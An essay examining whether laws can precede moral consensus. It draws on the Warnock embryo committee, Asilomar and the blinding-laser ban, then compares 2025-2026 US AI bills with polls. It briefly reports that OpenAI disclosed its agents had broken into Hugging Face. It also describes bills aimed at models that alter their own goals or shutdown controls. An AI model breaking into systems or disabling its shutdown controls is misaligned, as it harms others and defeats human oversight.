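Although a law might strengthen a moral view, it may also damage respect for law if it offends people's moral views. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argue that people defer to criminal law partly because they think it usually punishes the right people by the right amount. Each rule or verdict that seems unjust weakens this belief, they say, and makes people less willing to obey other laws or help the authorities. In *The Disutility of Injustice* (2010), Robinson and two colleagues reported experiments in which people who learned about seriously unjust outcomes said they were less willing to report crimes and assist investigators.

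What people say they would do is weak evidence, but Nadler has also tested something closer to actual behavior. In a 2005 experiment, participants learned about a man who had watched passively while his friend committed a violent crime. Most felt strongly that he deserved punishment. Some read that he was punished and others that he wasn't. They then acted as jurors in an unrelated mock trial, and those who had read that he wasn't punished were much more likely to disregard the judge's instructions. In this case people thought the law was too lenient, so a legislature can't avoid the problem simply by punishing less.

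Mullen and Nadler (2008) had strong supporters of abortion rights read about a legal outcome that either agreed or conflicted with their views, and lent them pens to fill in a questionnaire. Those who read about the conflicting outcome were more likely to steal the pen.

Acemoglu and Jackson's model gives another reason why a bad law could weaken other laws. Suppose a strict drug law turns half a neighbourhood into lawbreakers. Those people can no longer call the police about a burglary without risking attention to themselves, so burglars have less to fear. This can happen even if respect for the law does not decline. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest decriminalising moderate versions of the first offence so that more people can help enforce the law against the second. They also find that a second law about as strict as the first can increase obedience to both, because people who obey both can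 report people who break either.

A single disputed law is unlikely to do much damage. The experiments in which people stole pens or defied the law as mock jurors show that moral anger can spread to unrelated behaviour within an hour, but not that it lasts for years or leads people to commit serious crimes. Nadler notes that most people have no strong moral feelings about most legal rules, and Green noted that American criminal law has continued to operate despite its distance from public opinion.

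Where people disagree strongly, any law will seem unjust to somebody. Bilz and Nadler use abortion as their example, since either permitting or banning it offends the moral convictions of millions. If a legislature waits for consensus, the old law stays in force, and people who think it unjust may lose respect for law.

### Stoddard's conditions

The American gay-rights lawyer Thomas Stoddard tried to explain why some laws alter only legal rights while others alter how people think. In *Bleeding Heart* (1997), he called these effects "rule-shifting" and "culture-shifting". New Zealand had banned discrimination against lesbians and gay men in 1993, giving them protection that most Americans lacked. When Stoddard spent time there, he was surprised to find that many gay New Zealanders still kept their lives hidden. He contrasted this with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which followed years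 of protest and months of public argument in Congress. He proposed four conditions for a law to shift a culture:

- The change is broad or profound.
- The public knows about it.
- People generally regard it as legitimate.
- The authorities enforce it continuously.

Stoddard thought legislation met these conditions more easily than court rulings did, because a campaign for a bill makes the public discuss it and a vote gives the result more authority.

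The conditions fit several of the laws described so far. The Apprentices Act of 1802 did not meet the enforcement condition. Everyone knew about Prohibition, and it was a profound change, but many people never regarded it as legitimate. Sweden's ban met the first three conditions but had little formal enforcement, which suggests that continuous punishment may be unnecessary when most people already agree with a law. *Obergefell* fits less well, because the court ruling shifted perceived norms within weeks.

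Stoddard drew his conditions from a few examples and did not test them on a larger set of laws. They are also vague enough to invite circular reasoning, since it is easy to call a legal change profound after the culture has shifted. Legitimacy is the hardest condition for an early law to meet. If it means that people accept the law's moral premise, a law can shift a culture only after most of the shift has happened. If it means that they accept the legislature's right to decide, as Waldron would argue, a disputed law can meet the condition on the day it passes. The Civil Rights Act supports the second reading for the country as a whole, but many white Southerners rejected both the Act's premise and Congress's right to impose it, and federal officials had to enforce it in the South against local resistance.

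## How have new technologies been regulated while people disagreed about the morals?

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen people, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policy on fertility treatment and human embryology. The first baby conceived by *in vitro fertilisation* (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory, had been born four years earlier, and no statute covered the embryos that doctors and scientists were creating. The committee's members never agreed on the moral standing of an embryo, but they still proposed a criminal law. Parliament enacted one in 1990, and its central limit is still in force.

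### The Warnock committee

The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) warned of "real dangers in the law intervening too fast and too extensively" where the public had reached no clear consensus. The people and organisations who sent in evidence held strong and very different moral views, but the committee thought they generally agreed that "some principles or other" should govern the new techniques.

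This agreement was thin, because someone who opposed all embryo research and a scientist who wanted to keep embryos for three weeks could both say there should be a limit. The committee also inferred this agreement from people who had chosen to write in. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, acknowledged that the people most certain of their views are usually the most vocal, so others can mistake their opinions for public opinion.

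The members started by asking how it is right to treat an embryo, rather than when life begins. Nobody denied that an embryo is alive, but so are an egg and a sperm. They thought any answer to whether an embryo is a person would already contain a judgement about how people ought to treat it, even though the question sounds factual.

Three members of the committee opposed all experiments on embryos because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. Four would have let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment but not create embryos for research. The other nine would have allowed both. So the committee supported some research by thirteen to three, but creating embryos for it by only nine to seven.

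The three who opposed all experiments argued from the embryo's potential to become a person. An embryo will develop into one in the right environment, whereas an egg on its own never will, whatever its surroundings. Warnock was not persuaded, because an embryo in a dish also needs something more, a womb, and she saw no duty to provide one in every case. Both sides accepted the same biology, so no experiment could have settled the argument.

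The majority proposed a compromise that would give an embryo some legal protection, though less than a child. Scientists would need a licence for each project and would have to show that its aims required human embryos. An independent authority with a lay chair would issue the licences and send inspectors. Keeping an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days would be a crime. Warnock hoped for a law "to which, whatever their mental reservations, everyone would be prepared to consent", an aim close to what Waldron and Shapiro think law is for.

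The committee treated commercial surrogacy differently because it thought it had found something close to Devlin's shared morality on the issue. Warnock cited a questionnaire in the magazine *Woman*, in which over 90 per cent of readers apparently opposed the practice. The committee wanted to make it a crime to run a surrogacy agency. Parliament banned commercial agencies in 1985, about a year after the report, but took six years to legislate on embryo research. Moral agreement may explain much of the difference, but newspapers had also made a scandal of Britain's first commercial surrogate birth in January 1985.

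### The Act of 1990

Parliament might have banned embryo research altogether if it had legislated sooner. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for the second reading of Enoch Powell's private member's bill, which would have banned it. Opponents used up the time available for the bill, and it lapsed. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research.

The number of MPs voting against research fell by only 45, while the number voting for it rose by almost 300. Supporters therefore gained more by getting MPs to turn up than by converting opponents, although the 1987 election had also changed who sat in the Commons. In the meantime, medical bodies had set up a voluntary licensing scheme, and scientists had campaigned for research. Days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease. The delay gave supporters time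 to organise and show what research could do, but it did not produce moral agreement.

Ministers had drafted two versions of the main clause. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Parliament could either prohibit all embryo research or permit it for a limited range of purposes. Parliament chose to permit it. The Act forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the *primitive streak* appears, a heaping-up of cells that is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Because scientists could argue about when that happens, the Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days at the latest. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues the licences. Anyone with a conscientious objection may refuse to take part in the work.

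On the three-date test, the Act came before agreement on its moral premise, that people may destroy an early embryo for a good enough reason. A large minority still rejects that premise, but the law depended on a small number of clinics and laboratories to carry it out, not on this minority. Warnock reported that many scientists wanted legislation, partly to protect them from private prosecutions and disruption by opponents. The drink-driving law of 1967, by contrast, depended on police officers and judges who disliked it.

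### Germany and the United States

The West German government also appointed a commission on IVF in the 1980s. The Bundestag passed the Embryo Protection Act in October 1990, shortly before the British Act became law. The German Act makes it a crime to fertilise an egg for any purpose except pregnancy, or to use an embryo for anything that does not help to preserve it. Offenders face up to three years in prison. The memory of Nazi medicine and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity gave opponents of embryo research a stronger position than they had in Britain.

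In 1979, before Warnock reached the same limit, a US federal Ethics Advisory Board concluded that research on embryos could be acceptable up to 14 days. Federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund such work, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress attaches to the annual health budget, has forbidden federal funding for research in which scientists create or destroy embryos. Congress has never passed a general statute on embryo research.

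| | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on embryos left over from IVF | Legal up to 14 days, with a licence | A crime | Legal in most states, without federal money |
| Creating embryos for research | Legal up to 14 days, with a licence | A crime | Legal in most states, without federal money |
| Who must obey the national rule | Everyone | Everyone | Recipients of federal money |
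| Who approves each project | HFEA | Nobody | No national body |

The American arrangement spares objectors from paying for research they consider wrong. But it protects embryos in private laboratories less than British law does, and it supports scientists less. Both sides might therefore have preferred something like the British Act, if opponents had been willing to vote for a law that authorised any destruction of embryos.

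Germany's law is closer to one side's moral view, and later German governments had to make exceptions to it. German scientists wanted to use stem cells that foreign laboratories had taken from embryos. In 2002 the Bundestag banned imports in general but allowed cells obtained before 1 January of that year, so that German demand could not lead anyone to destroy another embryo. Each import needed official approval. In 2008 the Bundestag moved the cut-off date to May 2007. So although Germany had rejected the British compromise, it handled the next dispute with a fixed date and a licensing system.

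### Was 14 days arbitrary?

The Warnock committee conceded that embryos develop continuously and that no stage is biologically more important than another. It still wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and its witnesses proposed several.

| Proposed limit | Reason | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | The embryo begins to implant in the womb | Several groups |
| Days 11 to 13 | Implantation is complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
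| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| A few days before day 22 or 23 | The embryo cannot yet feel pain | People who judged research by pleasure and pain |

The British Medical Association proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research, and the committee agreed. The primitive streak appears on about the fifteenth day, and until then one embryo can still become identical twins. The committee regarded the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual. Critics reply that a thing can be an individual even if it might later divide, as a flatworm can.

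Warnock rejected pain as the test because it would have allowed a scientist to keep an embryo for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. She called the judgement behind the limit "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental", though she did not think that counted against it. According to *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, published by the British fertility and genetics charity PET, the committee also specified days because she wanted a number that everyone could apply consistently, and she insisted that the choice was not totally arbitrary.

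That defence is reasonable, because the committee had grounds for choosing a limit of about two weeks and the exact day was a convention, like the 80 milligrams in the drink-driving law. But those grounds convince only people who already think an embryo's moral importance grows as it develops. In a 1984 House of Lords debate published by UK Parliament, a critic complained that the committee had denied embryos the status of persons without defining a person. He thought that no later moment mattered as much as fertilisation. BioEdge reports the opposite objection from the bioethicist John Harris, who thought that the rule rested on an outmoded system of values and that a limit of 21 days would let scientists learn much more.

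### The limit in 2026

For its first 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research did not hinder scientists. According to a first-person comment published by PET, apparently by Warnock herself, nobody had kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days until 2016, when researchers destroyed one at 13 days to obey the law. The writer thought a workable law needed "a degree of invariability" and reluctantly advised scientists to make full use of the 14 days before asking for more.

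Many scientists have asked for a limit later than 14 days. In a 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that the law now requires laboratories to destroy embryos at 14 days, and that a later limit might help researchers understand miscarriage and congenital disorders. According to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, the HFEA's chief executive announced the recommendation at the charity's 2024 conference. The reason for stopping at 28 days is practical, because researchers can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Unlike Warnock's reason, it concerns what scientists need rather than what the embryo has become.

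The anti-abortion group Right To Life UK opposes the change and points out that the HFEA made a "case for change" in its own consultation. The Nuffield Council found some public support for an extension. Neither consultation responses nor a finding of some support can show what most people think, especially about a subject few have considered.

British ministers have been slow to respond to the HFEA's 2023 proposals for updating the Act. PoliticsHome reported that the government had made no formal reply. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2026), a health minister said that the government was "continuing to engage" with the regulator. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records that a former head of the HFEA opened a Lords debate in June on whether fertility law was adequate. In its briefing, *House of Lords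 debate* (2026), the HFEA said that much of the Act was fit for purpose but other parts were increasingly out of date.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule. Papers from the HFEA (2026) show that the regulator expected the Council's report that autumn. On its *Public dialogue* web page, updated in December 2026, the Council invited people to consider three approaches to the limit.

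Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research. Warnock's committee had split nine to seven on the same question. The Dutch lower house had approved the bill by 90 to 59 in December 2025. Scientists may keep these embryos for no more than 14 days and may not implant them. Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026) explains that a central committee must approve every project. Two Christian parties voted against the law in both houses, and the Christian Democrats were divided.

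Warnock's three dissenters predicted in 1984 that permission to use leftover embryos would create pressure to make embryos for research and to keep them for longer. They were right about the pressure, as the Dutch law and the British proposals show. They also expected the limits to be relaxed. Neither country has yet relaxed the 14-day limit, but it has only constrained research in practice for about ten years.

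### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread a toxin or a cancer-causing gene. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the experiments the group considered most dangerous. The group had no power to enforce the request, but researchers generally complied.

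About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They proposed matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would put off a few kinds of experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

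The Asilomar organisers obtained this agreement partly by leaving out the hardest subjects, the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique in weapons. They invited journalists and a few lawyers, but the public had no part in the decision. Hardly anyone disputed the remaining premise, that scientists should not endanger their neighbours by accident. Participants disagreed mainly about the size of the risk, which further experiments could help to measure. The organisers had removed most of the moral disagreement beforehand, so the embryo laws are better evidence than Asilomar that people can make rules despite such disagreement.

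The participants at Asilomar chose not to discuss biological weapons, but that risk could not safely wait. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was secretly expanding a weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Guidelines for American laboratories could not have prevented this, but Asilomar's reputation as a success depends on judging it only by the risks that were discussed there.

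The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH funding, although other federal agencies adopted them and many companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The main penalty for violating the guidelines was the loss of grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients in Israel and Italy experimental gene therapy that his university had not approved. He lost federal grants as a result, but a privately funded scientist would have had less to fear.

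Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped decide how their city would regulate recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents to examine them. The board listened to both sides for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. In 1977 the city made the rules binding on every laboratory within its limits, regardless of who funded the research. Scientists had feared that a lay board would ban their work, so the outcome is a small piece of evidence against leaving the public out. But this is only one university city, and its residents may have been unusually sympathetic to science.

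### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. No army had used such weapons widely. The ban is a protocol to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban. The United States resisted until shortly before the conference, when its Defense Department renounced these weapons. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China.

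Since the nineteenth century, governments had accepted the moral premise behind the ban on blinding weapons, that armies should not cause more suffering than they need to put an enemy out of action. It is debatable whether this rules out blinding, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill one another, and most people would rather be blind than dead. Supporters of the ban answered that blinding weapons would add lifelong disability to war without replacing the weapons that already killed. Governments could accept the ban without settling this argument, and some may have mainly wanted to protect their own soldiers' eyesight.

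Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. They could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, and blinding someone as a side effect of using a laser for another military purpose was not a breach. The protocol did not forbid states from developing or storing the banned weapons, and it created no inspectors. No major army had built its plans around a blinding laser, although a Chinese company had recently offered one for sale and the United States had been developing its own.

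Governments at the same conference also tried to tighten the rules on landmines and failed. Mines had killed and maimed many civilians, so the moral case was at least as strong, but armies around the world relied on them. Mostly the same governments considered both weapons, so a more convincing explanation for the different results than moral agreement is how much armies would have had to give up. That also makes the laser ban a weak precedent for banning superintelligence, which companies are already spending heavily to build.

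### What each device needed

*A bright line* needs something that officials can measure. Fourteen days after fertilisation is a clear limit for an embryo, but scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilisation, so there is no date to count from. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) includes these embryo models among the subjects that the next update of French bioethics law might affect. A line is also much easier to defend when nobody yet wants to cross it, as was the case in Britain until 2016 and largely still is for the states that banned blinding lasers.

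A licensing body needs the legislature to decide clearly what it may permit. Warnock's committee insisted that Parliament, not the licensing authority, should decide whether scientists could create embryos for research. Otherwise the authority would have had to settle the moral dispute again with each application. Licensing also works better when licence-holders want to stay on good terms with the regulator. Minutes from the HFEA (2026) describe high compliance among clinics and note that its licensing committee has limited powers, which might not be enough in a more defiant industry. Another weakness is that a government can stop research that needs a body's approval by leaving the body without members, as the American Ethics Advisory Board shows. The government then never has to defend a ban.

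*A review date* depends on the legislature keeping to it. France's first bioethics laws, passed in 1994, were due for review within five years, but parliament did not revise them until 2004. The next two revisions, due by 2009 and 2018, came in 2011 and 2021. Even so, each review brought the subject back to parliament. Britain's 1990 Act set no date for reviewing its 14-day limit on embryo research, so scientists have had to persuade ministers to find time for a review. The NIH could revise its recombinant DNA guidelines without a vote in Congress, and it relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe. New evidence could justify those changes because the dispute had been about danger, but it cannot settle whether a 20-day-old embryo deserves more protection than a 14-day-old one.

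*A narrow scope* works only if the omitted questions can wait or other laws already cover them. The government kept abortion out of Warnock's remit, which spared her committee an argument that might have overwhelmed it. But this led to inconsistency, and the committee itself called it "totally illogical" to control research on very early embryos strictly while using less formal rules for research on live aborted foetuses. Asilomar's narrow agenda had a more serious drawback, because the 1972 weapons treaty that might have covered the omitted danger had no inspectors to enforce it.

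## Do AI laws ask for more moral agreement than the public already has?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. A bill that reached the US Congress in September 2026 would ban anyone from building superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some offenders. Most Americans want AI regulated, but the same person could think the California law plainly fair and the federal bill outrageous. General support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the public agrees with a particular law. Whether a law is ahead of public morals depends on whether the public already accepts the premise behind it.

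Most of the AI laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 rest on at least one of five premises, which the table lists from least to most demanding. The poll figures are American, and all but the first date from September or October 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Premise | Poll evidence | Laws and bills that rely on it | Law compared with opinion |
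|---|---|---|---|
| Developers owe the public information | 76% think businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, EU AI Act | Roughly level |
| Outsiders should test models | 86% would make developers meet independent safety standards | EU AI Act in part; FRONTIER Act (bill) | US federal law is behind |
| Government may halt a model | About 80% think it highly important that government keep AI under human control | EU AI Act; AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | US federal law is probably behind |
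| Building superintelligence is wrong for now | 48% want a pause in AI development; 30% would stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate them | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill); Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | The bills are somewhat ahead |
| Individuals deserve prison for deploying dangerous systems | Only indirect: 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | The same two | The bills are probably well ahead |

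The figures of 86, 74 and 30 per cent come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The 80 per cent figure is from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The 48 per cent figure is from a mid-September online survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

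### Why concern is not consensus

Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This belief about danger doesn't settle who would be to blame or what the government may do about it; many people, for example, are afraid of flying without blaming anyone.

In the Politico survey, 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted a pause in its development. At least one adult in seven therefore saw such a risk but did not want a pause. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 61 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development to continue. Sampling error alone could produce that four-point gap. Among Kamala Harris voters, 58 per cent wanted a pause and 28 per cent did not.

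People can also support the same rule for different reasons. Some of the 86 per cent who wanted independent safety standards probably feared a catastrophe, while others may have wanted to protect their jobs or disliked the companies. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A standard that tested only whether a model could help make a biological weapon would do nothing for someone worried about losing a job. Prohibition's supporters had the same problem when Congress had to define "intoxicating".

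Answers depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer. AP-NORC found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast". Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, and 47 per cent chose slowing down while 30 per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Politico asked whether to pause or carry on, 22 per cent did not know. Using polls from the same month, a campaigner could therefore claim that 77 per cent want to slow or stop AI, that 48 per cent want to pause it, or that 30 per cent want to stop it.

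These questions also ask only for the respondent's own opinion, so they do not measure the perceived norm.

Many respondents had probably never thought about how a government might license an AI model, so the Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, describes the benefits of AI and the worries about it before asking for their views. This method comes closer than an ordinary poll to meeting Ronald Dworkin's demand that a moral position rest on reasons, but it is a worse guide to what people think when nobody has briefed them.

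### What developers must publish

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the law, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

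These duties rest on the premise that companies should tell people about the risks they expose them to. Americans had accepted something close to that for food and medicine by 1906. In April 2025, 73 per cent of American adults thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, and 69 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI; by March 2026 the figures had risen to 76 and 74 per cent (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The first survey came five months before SB 53, so on the three-date test the law followed opinion. The poll is an imperfect match for the law, because it asked a national sample about businesses that use AI, and SB 53 is a Californian law about companies that build it.

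In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later the legislature returned with a less demanding bill that focused mainly on disclosure.

The federal government has asked for less than the states have. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House accord with AI companies is also voluntary. Such schemes need no agreement from the public and very little from the companies, because a company that rejects the premise can decline to take part.

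### Tests by outsiders

The main federal bill on testing is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

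The bill grew out of a draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and required an audit every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

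Exact numbers like these settle part of the moral argument in advance, as the 80-milligram limit did for drink-driving. But they only define what counts as a catastrophe. According to Fathom, the bill holds companies and verifiers to the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", so somebody still has to decide what chance of 50 deaths is low enough. Two verifiers who agreed on every fact about a model could still disagree about what chance is acceptable.

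The June draft also had developers hire their own auditors, who might be as lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838. The power to revoke an auditor's licence should discourage this, but a regulator may not discover the leniency until a model has done harm.

Public support for independent standards is too broad for public disagreement to explain the lack of a federal law. Saxena quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". He and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills for different committees, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The sharpest dispute is over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter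 state laws and override only weaker ones. A week later she had not released the text of a new bill.

In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

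The delay to the FRONTIER Act is poor evidence of moral disagreement, because the dispute is over state and federal power, not whether outsiders should test dangerous products. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Arguments over state and federal power also delayed American laws on pure food and child labour, long after most people had accepted the premises behind them.

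### The power to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill gives the details:

- It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.
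- Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and report covered incidents within 15 days.
- Ordinary penalties could reach $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

Governments can already recall cars and seize medicines, so the idea that they may take dangerous products off the market is familiar. About eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which fits well with that idea. Lau and colleagues report that even a business leaders' group, the Leadership Now Project, has called for government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

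The public agrees less on who should hold the power. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI but agreed little on who should regulate it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found that 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Lieu's bill would have Trump's Department of Homeland Security give the orders.

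People can believe that someone should be able to shut down an AI model and still object when a particular official does it. The first shutdown order would show whether they do. The company might tell customers who relied on the model that the danger was speculative and the official partisan, and many of them would have no way to check.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September (S. 5493) and Casar in the House a day later (H.R. 10538). Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

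The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause covering any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department had staff and safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems or release new ones. Since the restriction on deployment applies to unreleased systems, most people could presumably keep using the AI tools they already had, so the pause would require little of the public.

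The ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their 23 September press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

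The earlier wording could arguably have covered models that companies were already selling. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have long beaten people at some specialised tasks, so even under the later wording, regulators would have to judge when the range of such tasks had become too broad. Supporters of a ban may have in mind a machine that could overthrow a government, but the law may also cover a very good AI research assistant.

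In an article for *The Atlantic*, summarised in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), Sanders appealed to public opinion with three figures: 91 per cent of Americans want guardrails for AI, 74 per cent distrust the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent fear that AI could threaten human survival. All three match Quinnipiac's findings, but none is about a ban. A better measure from the same poll is the 30 per cent who would stop the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Even that option is temporary, so someone who chose it could consistently support the pause in Sanders's bill and oppose the permanent ban.

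Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed something closer to what those respondents chose. In September he gave CNBC a summary of his planned Human Control Over AI Act. The act would ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the work, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban requires people to accept only that building such systems now is wrong. By December Khanna was also calling for a global pause on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human capabilities, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

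Both plans also rely on agreements with other countries, which Democrats and Republicans disagree about more. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans would put protecting the public interest first in AI policy. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

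Some of the people the ban would restrain support it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed it. Staff who accept a law's premise could matter a great deal to its enforcement, because they are best placed to notice and report a secret training run. A few endorsements don't show how common this view is among their colleagues.

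### Prison for developers

The two plans differ in whom they would punish. Under Sanders's bill, people acting without a company and certain company decision-makers could be imprisoned for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Khanna's plan would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches or logging, or for anyone to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

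Khanna's offences are easier for a juror to accept. An engineer who switches off a legally required safety system has acted deliberately, and people tend to condemn that even if they have no opinion about AI. A charge of recklessness is harder to accept, because the jury would have to decide that a defendant ignored an unreasonable risk of creating something that has never existed, while expert witnesses disagreed about how large the risk was. Jurors were reluctant to convict careless steamboat crews even though they knew what a burst boiler did.

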